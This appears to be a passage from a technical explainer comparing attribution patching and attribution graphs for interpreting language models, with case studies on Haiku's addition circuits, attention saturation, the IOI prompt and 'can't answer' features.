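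Individual case studies support the general structure of the graphs. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which changed the last digit but kept the size about right. But in many experiments the researchers had to push features to negative values to change the output noticeably, and they often chose the layer where the intervention worked best. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether the edges have the right size.

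*DifFRACT* (2026) applies the approach to FLUX.1, an image generator, and also checks the graphs by removing features from the original model. It reports accuracy comparable to that of Ameisen and colleagues, although the two tests weren't identical.

### Linear between two inputs, or around one?

When the saturated head's attention score falls from 6 to −2, the gradient used in attribution patching predicts only about 2% of the change in attention weight, and an attribution graph with fixed attention predicts none. When the score rises from −2 to 6, the gradient estimate is only about 4% too low, but the graph still predicts no change. Fixing attention therefore also removes effects that a gradient would have estimated well.

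The graph's direct edges need no approximation, so more gradients or curvature corrections wouldn't improve them. Any disagreement with the real model comes from the transcoder or from what the researcher held fixed. A researcher can check a doubtful attribution patching score with one patched run, but checking a graph requires perturbing the real model and following the effects through many features.

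The methods also explain different things. On the IOI prompt, attribution patching helps explain why the model answers "Mary" instead of "John" when the giver changes. An attribution graph traces what produced the logit for "Mary" on one prompt, so it can also include features that activate on English text or make any name likely.

By default, an attribution graph contains only active features, which makes it harder to see why something didn't happen. In Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that the model suppresses when it recognises a name. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan would leave these features out because they are off. To find them, the researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. They expect many future circuit analyses to need such pairs too.
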